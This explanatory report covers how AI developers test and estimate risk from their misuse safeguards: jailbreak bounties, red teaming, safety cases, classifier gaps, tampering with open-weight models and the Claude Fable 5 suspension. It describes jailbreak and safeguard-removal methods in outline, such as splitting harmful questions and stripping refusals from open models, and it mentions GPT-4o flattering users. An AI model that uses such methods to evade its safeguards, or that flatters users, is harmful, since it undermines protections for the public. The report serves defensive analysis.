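Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 flagged accounts a year, and 10 belong to people who will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, reviewers might report 3 of the 10 along with 30 harmless people. Under a looser rule, they might report 6 along with 300. The looser rule would lead them to report three more attackers but also 270 more harmless people, or 90 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that tradeoff if the police responded with a careful conversation, but far fewer would accept it if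 the response were an armed raid.

OpenAI's new criteria would catch the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but this is weak evidence that they are good, because reporting every violent conversation would have caught her too. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reports and how many of them the police consider dangerous. In the letter, O'Leary promises work on transparency about reporting but gives no figures.

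## How are safeguards tested, and how is the remaining risk estimated?

Developers test their safeguards mainly by having people try to break them, a practice called red teaming. They use their own staff, hire outside specialists, or offer rewards to anyone who reports a weakness (a bug bounty). Estimating the remaining risk is harder than finding weaknesses, because a developer also has to work out how many people want to cause harm, how skilled they are, and how soon they would give up.

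Testers can attack one safeguard at a time or all of them together. According to the Frontier Model Forum, separate tests make it easier to locate a weakness, while combined tests give a better idea of how the system will behave in real use. Combined tests can also reveal problems that arise only when the parts interact. Developers need combined tests because different layers often miss the same requests.

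### Red teams and bounties

Anthropic runs a bounty for biological jailbreaks through HackerOne, a company that recruits security researchers to test other firms' systems. Approved hackers sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a model protected by classifiers. They try to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, and an automated system grades the results. A new universal jailbreak can earn up to $45,000. Between May 2025 and February 2026, the programme averaged over 100 active hackers a month.

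Hackers can also earn smaller sums for jailbreaks that are not fully universal. This is sensible because a jailbreak that worked on 90% of harmful questions would succeed on all eight questions only about 43% of the time, so a programme that paid only for a perfect score would miss some dangerous techniques.

Bounty hunters have advantages over criminals because they get free accounts and permission to attack the model. But a bounty attracts only people who think the reward is worth their time, and someone who finds a jailbreak might get more for it elsewhere. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for jailbreaks, partly because a market price above its own reward could undermine the bounty programme.

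Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test safeguards by attacking companies' models. They found universal jailbreaks for earlier models in minutes but needed hours for later, better-protected ones. The extra time would deter someone acting on impulse but would barely slow a group with equally skilled people and months to spend. Few groups have such people, and a novice working alone might take far longer than AISI's specialists.

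The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Thezvi doubts that even AISI is close to the limit of what attackers could find. If that doubt is justified, a month with few reports to the bounty programme is weak evidence that few jailbreaks exist.

A developer could use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many jailbreaks neither has found. If bounty hunters find 6 jailbreaks and a government team finds 10, 3 of which the hunters also found, the government team has found half of the hunters' jailbreaks. If it has also found about half of all jailbreaks, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 13, so about 7 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the easy ones first.

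### What a clean test proves

In the simplest case, testers make 300 attempts and all of them fail. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes the probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0099$$

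If none of 300 attempts to get past a safeguard succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. For any test with no successes, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

Even this gives only modest assurance, because if the true rate were just under 1%, another 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

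Anthropic's early classifier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, which by the same reasoning suggests a rate below one per 1,000 hours of effort. But 100 hackers each spending ten hours a month would total 1,000 hours, so the result is compatible with a new universal jailbreak every month.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. If the 300 attempts are 30 small variations on each of ten ideas, and the variations on an idea all succeed or fail together, the testers have effectively made only ten attempts. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 26%.

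A more serious problem is that attackers after release learn from their failures, read what others publish and concentrate on whatever works, so their attacks can't be treated as a random sample. A test in which no attack succeeds is good evidence about the attacks the testers tried and close variants, but much weaker evidence about attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

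Testers who find a jailbreak need a way to tell developers and governments how serious it is. Anthropic has proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. The scale is an early draft, which the company is developing with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using powerful models to secure software.

The CJS scale rates the severity of jailbreaks at five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor determines the level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes and adding up the scores.

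| Axis | Question | What raises the score | What gives a low or zero score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing that existing tools cannot do (zero) |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack does it work? | It works on many | It works on only one vulnerability (zero) |
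| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | The model does most of the work | The user needs great skill with language models |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret (zero) |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill the attacker still needs, and ease of weaponisation on how much skill they need with language models. For example, a jailbreak might be easy to use but produce many false leads along with a few real software flaws. It would score lower for capability gain because the attacker would need expertise to identify the real ones.

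The total score sets a minimum severity level. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger. They might do so if a narrow jailbreak had already revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick fix, or if the jailbreak became much worse when combined with another. They may not lower the level, which prevents a company from downgrading an embarrassing result, though the company could still choose low scores in the first place.

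A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a very common piece of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool could, and rates this as serious. If the same jailbreak led a model to the flaw today, it would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing from the model's help.

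This applies marginal risk to a single jailbreak. It is a good way for one developer to decide which problem to fix first, but if the same technique works on five companies' models, each company could count the other four models as existing tools and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0.

A score can also go out of date suddenly. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score as soon as it leaks.

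### From testers' effort to a decision

Severity levels rank jailbreaks but don't estimate how much harm they will cause. Clymer and colleagues try to estimate that harm in their safety case, which describes how an imaginary developer could argue that the misuse risk from its AI assistant is low.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. As AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some of them separately and combines the results. For instance, a red team might take 30 days to find a universal jailbreak. Other testers might find that the developer bans an account after about 20 harmful requests, and that getting another account takes five days. Someone who needs 60 answers would have to replace their account twice, so the safeguards would delay them by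 40 days in all.

The developer then puts this delay into an uplift model, along with estimates of what the AI can do and who might misuse it. Earlier, a novice with an unrestricted model needed 60 days for a harmful project, and safeguards added 40. To turn this into a risk estimate, suppose that 20 people a year begin such a project, that nobody can succeed without the model, and that one in 20 of those who persist long enough will succeed. If people's patience averages *m* days and follows an exponential distribution, a common choice for waiting times, the share who persist for *t* days is

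$$e^{-t/m}.$$

With an average patience of 50 days, the results are:

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.30 |
| Safeguards that add 40 days | 100 | 14% | 0.14 |
| Stronger safeguards that add 80 days | 140 | 6% | 0.06 |
| Stronger safeguards, but a public jailbreak cuts the delay to 5 days | 65 | 27% | 0.27 |

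A developer that has decided in advance to accept no more than 0.1 successes a year can release the model with the stronger set of safeguards but not with the first set.

After release, the developer keeps measuring, such as through a jailbreak bounty. In this example, the average stays below 0.1 as long as public jailbreaks are available less than about 18% of the time. If they become more common, the developer has to fix them faster, improve the safeguards or restrict the model. Clymer and colleagues consider this ongoing measurement an important part of the case, since a judgement made on release day would soon be out of date.

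The weakest input is how long would-be mass murderers persist, because nobody has good data on it. If the average were 200 days instead of 50, the stronger safeguards would reduce expected successes only from 0.74 to 0.50 a year, and the model would be far above the limit. It is also hard to translate the red team's 30 days into the time an attacker would need. A novice would probably be slower than a professional, but he could avoid all 30 days of work by copying someone else's jailbreak.

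Such a calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. A critic who thinks the estimate is too low has to say whether the number of attempts, the patience or the delay is wrong. AISI describes the safety case as one of several possible routes. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to help much even without safeguards, or work on protecting society from the attacks.

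### Anthropic's estimate of February 2026

In its first Risk Report, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". The argument resembles a safety case but does not end with a numerical risk estimate. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need help over weeks or months, and considered eight ways they could get it, one of which it redacted. It concluded that the most likely way, a good public universal jailbreak, was rarely available and that the others were unlikely.

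The assumption about months of help rests on how long it takes to make a biological weapon. Anthropic expects that people who have months to work will benefit much more from repeated advice than from a single conversation. Thezvi objects that a person might be stuck on only one or a few steps, which one conversation could solve. The laboratory trial with novices gives this objection some support, because the novices did fairly well at growing cells but most failed to assemble DNA. But access to AI helped few of them past that step, even though they could ask as often as they liked.

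Anthropic has a fallback if the assumption is wrong. Its classifiers are designed to block short requests for dangerous information as well as long projects, and its limited tests suggest that many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. Anthropic says it is less confident about the risk if it has to rely on this fallback.

In May 2025, Anthropic estimated that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in 5 to 10, or less often. The record was better than that as of February 2026, when the company knew of no public universal jailbreak for its classifiers. It was less sure about private ones. Searches of criminal forums had found none, but Anthropic could not tell whether none existed or the searchers had not got into the right places.

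The share of time that a jailbreak is available depends on how often people find one and how fast the developer fixes it. If a new one became public every 50 days and Anthropic took 5 days to fix it, jailbreaks would be available 10% of the time. If each fix took 20 days, they would be available 40% of the time. Slow fixes are a real concern because Anthropic acknowledged that jailbreaks it had learned of privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one.

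Even if jailbreaks really did work on only one day in ten, that would not stop a person who planned ahead. He could prepare dozens of questions, ask them all on a day when a jailbreak worked, and then spend months in a laboratory. The days without a working jailbreak would mainly hinder someone who met new problems along the way. If 20 problems arose one after another and he waited about a week for help with each, he would be delayed by about 20 weeks.

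Anthropic says its rating also holds for absolute risk across the industry. The May 2025 forecast is weak support for this. If ten companies' models each had a public jailbreak on one day in ten, independently, an attacker could find a working jailbreak on 65% of days. Anthropic's claim is more convincing if public jailbreaks are as rare as its later record suggests.

Anthropic gave reasons for considering the remaining routes less likely:

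- An attacker might find a universal jailbreak himself. But extensive red teaming had turned up only a limited number, and a fix for one often blocks others that exploit the same weakness.
- He might buy one. The seller would have to find buyers who would not report it for the bounty, and the purchase might expose the attacker.
- He might abuse a trusted user's exemption from the classifiers. Anthropic relies on vetting and monitoring to prevent this.
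- He might steal the model's parameters, or use a copy that another thief had made widely available. Anthropic thinks most attackers would find the theft very difficult, though it excludes sophisticated insiders and groups with a state's backing from that judgement.
- He might ask harmless-looking questions that add up to what he needs. Anthropic says that it designed its classifiers to limit this.

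The argument about harmless-looking questions needs the most additional evidence. In Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' experiment, splitting questions into harmless-looking parts got far more correct answers out of GPT-5 than the best jailbreak did. Anthropic's classifiers might do much better than GPT-5's refusals did, but a description of their design doesn't show that they do. The argument that red teams find few jailbreaks is also weaker if AISI keeps finding jailbreaks that Anthropic's other testers miss.

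Several unlikely routes can add up to more risk than the most likely one. If an attacker had a 1% chance of getting help through a public jailbreak and a 0.3% chance through each of seven other routes, those seven would add about 2.1%, about twice the risk from the jailbreak.

### The 133 million exchanges

The February estimate had a larger error, unrelated to jailbreaks. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated the 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even people with basic scientific training who wanted a weapon. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

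In February, Anthropic had said that if its classifiers went down and a model answered harmful requests as a result, it would treat that period as similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such failures to be rare. By then, however, the classifiers had been off every day for about nine months for people on the contractor platforms.

None of the seven published routes covered a platform where the classifiers were switched off. The closest was abuse of a trusted user's exemption. Anthropic had argued that its own vetting made such abuse unlikely, but it had not vetted the contractors. Thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have avoided them instead. Even skilled red teams would not discover such a platform by attacking the classifiers directly.

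The gap probably did not lead to an attack. A malicious contractor would have had to discover that the classifiers were off, which Anthropic did not know. If one person in a million wanted to build such a weapon, a random group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including such a person. But the group may not have been random. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the contracting companies, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough.

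This makes the later search of the transcripts less reassuring. Of the 1,197 transcripts that the search flagged, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and staff read only a random sample of 30 of those. In everything they read, they found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use but nothing clearly concerning. By the same reasoning as for a clean test, finding none in 30 means that up to about 9% of the 378, or some 35 transcripts, could still be concerning. Red teaming would also be the best cover for a malicious contractor, since asking for dangerous information was part of the job. Reading the remaining 348 would have shown whether any of the flagged transcripts were concerning, but not whether the model had failed to flag others.

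Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That reason depends on the assumption that an attacker needs months of help, so it too is weaker if thezvi is right about single conversations.

In August, The Next Web reports, Anthropic revised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. The company said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. A simple calculation shows why such a possibility can matter more than the original estimate. Suppose a developer calculates an annual risk of one in 100,000, but there is a 5% chance that it has overlooked a gap that makes the risk one in 1,000. The overall risk is then

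$$0.95\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}+0.05\times\frac{1}{1{,}000}\approx\frac{6}{100{,}000}.$$

That is six times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Halving that chance would reduce the risk far more than halving the number of jailbreaks.

### What do "low" and "very low" mean?

Anthropic's ratings of "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, so it is hard to tell how big a change Anthropic made. Two people could agree on a rating while having probabilities in mind that differ by a factor of 100.

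Thezvi reports that in August Anthropic gave three estimates for novel biological weapons: a 1% to 10% chance that any given well-resourced group attempts to develop one, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. For one group, these multiply to between one in 200,000 and one in 500. Anthropic treated a total of one in 50 per decade as near the high end of estimates and cited others as low as one in 20,000. Both totals would fit the calculation if there were about ten such groups.

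A risk of one in 50 per decade is about 0.2% a year. The International Monetary Fund projected in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the world $28 trillion in lost output by 2025. A 0.2% annual chance of an equally costly pandemic would mean an expected loss of $56 billion a year, not counting deaths. Anthropic expects the worst novel weapons to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. AI would be responsible for only part of this risk, and these figures do not measure how much.

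Thezvi thinks several of the probabilities are too low, given the history of state weapons programmes and laboratory accidents. Anthropic wrote in February that there was credible evidence of secret programmes. Multiplying the probabilities also ignores the links between them. A government determined enough to start a programme is probably more likely than average to spend the money needed to succeed, so the combined probability could be higher than the product of the separate averages.

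### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI began to set out its own approach to safety cases in September 2026, starting with training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

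These guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. They mostly address what a model might do on its own during training, whereas Clymer and colleagues consider how people might misuse it after release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers the whole life of a model. OpenAI aims to contain models during research, test their alignment and monitor them closely when staff begin to use them, and protect against misuse and misalignment after public release.

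A safety case is much easier to make for containment than for misuse. Engineers can repeatedly test whether a sealed environment blocks internet access, but developers can't run a similar test of how many people want to build a weapon or how long they would keep trying. Even a careful safety case for misuse will therefore depend more on judgement.

Outsiders have had few ways to check these judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The scheme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

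This kind of access could matter more than extra skill at jailbreaking. Anthropic already sent the same test prompts to its models on its own service and Amazon's and Google's clouds, to check that the classifiers blocked the same content on all three. Those tests did not reveal the gap on the contractor platforms, which the company had not considered a source of risk. An outside tester with only a customer's account would also have missed it. An assessor with a complete list of the places where the models ran might have found the gap in an afternoon by sending one forbidden question to each.

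## What protection is left when a model's weights are public?

A model's weights, also called its parameters, are the numbers set during training. Companies that publish weights include OpenAI, for some models, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). A developer can list every place where it runs a model itself, but not the places where other people run downloaded copies.

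### What disappears after a download

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current safeguards: filtering the training data, further training after pretraining, monitoring, access control, and tests before release. Monitoring and access control work only while the developer hosts the model. When users run the model themselves, the developer doesn't receive their conversations and has no accounts to ban. The developer can publish a safety classifier along with the weights, but users can switch it off.

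Developers also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

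Refusal training stays in the weights, but people can remove it by training the model further. They can also weaken refusals by accident when they train the model on harmless material. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that developers often test safety only on the original model, which makes the safeguards look more durable than they are.

People who lack the skill to alter a model can download one that somebody else has altered. Casper and colleagues report that people have disabled the safeguards in thousands of open text models, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse images. A safeguard in an open model therefore has to withstand the most skilled person who is willing to share an altered copy.

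### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals can't recover dangerous knowledge the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by filtering biology out of the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms taken from a collection of papers on dual-use biology, and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, about 8% of the main training data.

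The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. On the standard version of this test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

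The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

But 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless research collection's creators spent over $200,000 on it and its test questions, and a dangerous collection might require much rarer expertise.

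Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. An extra kind of safety training did, but no defence worked when the researchers both trained the models further and supplied them with documents. Someone who already has the right documents may not need much help from the model, though.

Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. It may not suit cybersecurity either, because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge. Filtering is also easy to get wrong, and Casper and colleagues note that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective.

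### Later tests of filtering

Later research supports filtering but complicates the explanation of why it works. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models and rearranged some of the unfiltered model's weights without changing its answers. Under the same attack, the rearranged model relearned the material more slowly than a filtered model. Some of the filtered models' resistance may therefore have come from how their weights were arranged rather than from missing knowledge. The result applies only to these models and to the amount of training tested.

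A model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject may also fail to recognise requests it should refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering whole documents out of the training data made models harder to teach when to refuse, but filtering out only the dangerous passages made refusal training work better than it did on unfiltered models.

*Deep Ignorance* used small models, and filtering could become weaker as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in the larger ones. The largest open models are hundreds of times bigger than that, so the trend may not hold for them.

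Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later trained the model on those genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so this result does not show how much protection the filtering gave.

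### Training that resists tampering

A developer can go beyond filtering and make a model bad at learning a subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but regularly added steps that made them worse at predicting medical text. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered text then took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Medicine was only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a company would have to build the method into pretraining, the most expensive stage of making a model.

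Some defences modify a finished model, which takes less computing power. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes one against automated tools that remove refusals without any training. These tools look for the internal signal behind a refusal, so the defence adds a decoy signal. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. On a version of Llama 3, it cut the standard attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%.

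Attackers who knew about the decoy and adapted to it succeeded up to 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best of the more resource-intensive defences. The researchers also assumed that attackers would not train the model, although many could. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that leading defences designed to resist further training failed against attacks that involve no training. Attackers can therefore choose whichever method the developer did not prepare for.

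### How far behind are open models?

The best open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, depending on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated computer networks that take many steps to attack. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared their overall abilities, including in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

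| Open model | Tester | What it tested | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | 7 months |

The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in hacking ability for open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI cautions that its results do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances.

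### How Chinese open models respond to harmful requests

When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks that stated a malicious purpose, even with a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that didn't state one. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than other Chinese models.

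The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test. GLM-5.2 seems to refuse mainly when the user admits to a bad purpose, and a competent criminal would not admit to one.

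Other Chinese models were no stricter about hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. The safeguards of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. All these results understate how easily people can misuse the models, because the testers left the refusal training in place.

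Outsiders can rarely compare such findings with the developers' own. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports on a study of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies. By launch day, the companies had published model-specific safety results for only nine of these releases, though they may have tested others privately.

Some companies have become more cautious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, describes Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

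In December 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would approve downloads separately from its online service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will compare each model with the best open and closed models in four areas, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological hazards. If a model matches the best closed models in any of these areas, DeepSeek will publish that model's weights only after documenting a safety margin.

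DeepSeek will test models without the filters used in its online service. This is more realistic than testing the service, but the models still have their refusal training. Tse and colleagues recommend also testing what a model can do after deliberate tampering, because a tampered model is much closer to what an attacker would use.

### Are safeguards on closed models pointless?

If open models follow so closely, safeguards on closed models may seem futile. The argument goes roughly like this:

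1. An attacker needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if it isn't the best one available.
2. Within months, an open model will be as capable as today's closed models.
3. The attacker can remove the open model's safeguards or download a copy without them.
4. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay the attacker by a few months at most, while they inconvenience honest users every day.

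This argument is strongest for crimes that need little ability. In the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, an altered version of a small Llama model was more useful than much stronger models that sometimes refused. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that one attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' prices.

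But a delay of even a few months before open models catch up can help defenders. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders with access to it repair half of the remaining flaws every two months. If an open model catches up after four months, attackers can use it to find the 250 flaws that are left. If it takes seven months, only about 88 are left. The delay helps much less if defenders can't use the closed model or nobody installs the repairs. It may also help less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

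The strongest abilities can also stay protected for longer than the average gap suggests. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored higher than GLM-5.2 on a test of developing exploits for 41 software flaws. But it never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The closed models' advantage is incomplete, since Kimi K3 finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts.

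Many offenders take the easiest tool and give up if it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, though highly motivated attackers are a concern. If 100 people ask a closed model for harmful help and 30 of them switch to an altered open model after a refusal, the safeguards have still stopped the other 70. The affiliates of ShinyHunters used Claude even though open models were available, which suggests that closed models offered them something open models did not. For abuse images, however, altered open models are the easiest tool, so safeguards on closed models prevent much less.

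Safeguards on closed models may slow the development of open ones. Fable's safeguards, for example, pushed Zhipu towards less protected models for its training data. The effect was probably modest, but the argument that people can use open models instead of closed ones wrongly treats the pace of open development as fixed.

The argument is therefore fairly convincing for phishing emails and basic fraud, and weak for attacks that only the newest models can carry out.

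### What open models are good for

Closing all models would remove benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company. Users can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. The developer cannot withdraw it or change it without warning. Researchers can study its internal workings, and some of AISI's safety research depends on this.

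Open models also help defenders. An independent security researcher who can't get verified access to a closed model can run an open one instead. Tse and colleagues add that open weights reduce the world's dependence on a few powerful companies and countries. That benefit is real, although Z.ai has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### Defences outside AI

Defences outside the model, such as the email scanners that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, work equally well whether the model is closed, open or stolen. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain that begins when someone gains access to a dangerous capability. Once the weights are public, a developer can do little about that first step, so society has to interrupt the chain at a later one.

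Screening DNA orders is one example. Laboratories often buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer learned what to order from Claude, an altered open model or a textbook. But a determined buyer can look for a company that doesn't check, which is a good reason to make screening mandatory. Comparing orders with known organisms may also miss a new design.

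Software repairs can protect against attackers regardless of which model they use. Suppose 40 of 100 attackers use a closed model and 60 use an altered open one. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would stop at most 40, and fewer if some switched to the open one. A repair that 70% of organisations install protects those organisations from any of the 100 attackers who rely on that flaw, but leaves the other 30% exposed. Open models can also help with repairs, because a company can use one to search its private code for flaws without showing the code to anyone else.

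To decide whether a release is safe, Tse and colleagues weigh what a model can do, who might misuse it and where people will run it against how much harm society can prevent or absorb. The same open model could therefore be too dangerous to release this year but acceptable later, if DNA companies screen their orders and organisations repair their software in the meantime. For this to happen, defences have to improve faster than open models do, and the developer cannot take the weights back if they don't.

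## Who decides how much remaining risk is acceptable?

Developers usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. In June 2026, the US government overruled Anthropic's decision to release Claude Fable 5, and the two sides spent more than two weeks negotiating over a single jailbreak. The episode showed how little agreement there was about which weaknesses should stop a release and who should judge them.

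### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cyberdefenders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, AISI and outside firms had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

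Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says this is the first time US export controls are known to have been used this way.

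The Commerce Department cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about the jailbreak. The worry is understandable because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a jailbreak released those abilities, any criminal or foreign spy with a Fable account could use them.

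Nearly all the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. By its account, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known but did not mention the exploit code.

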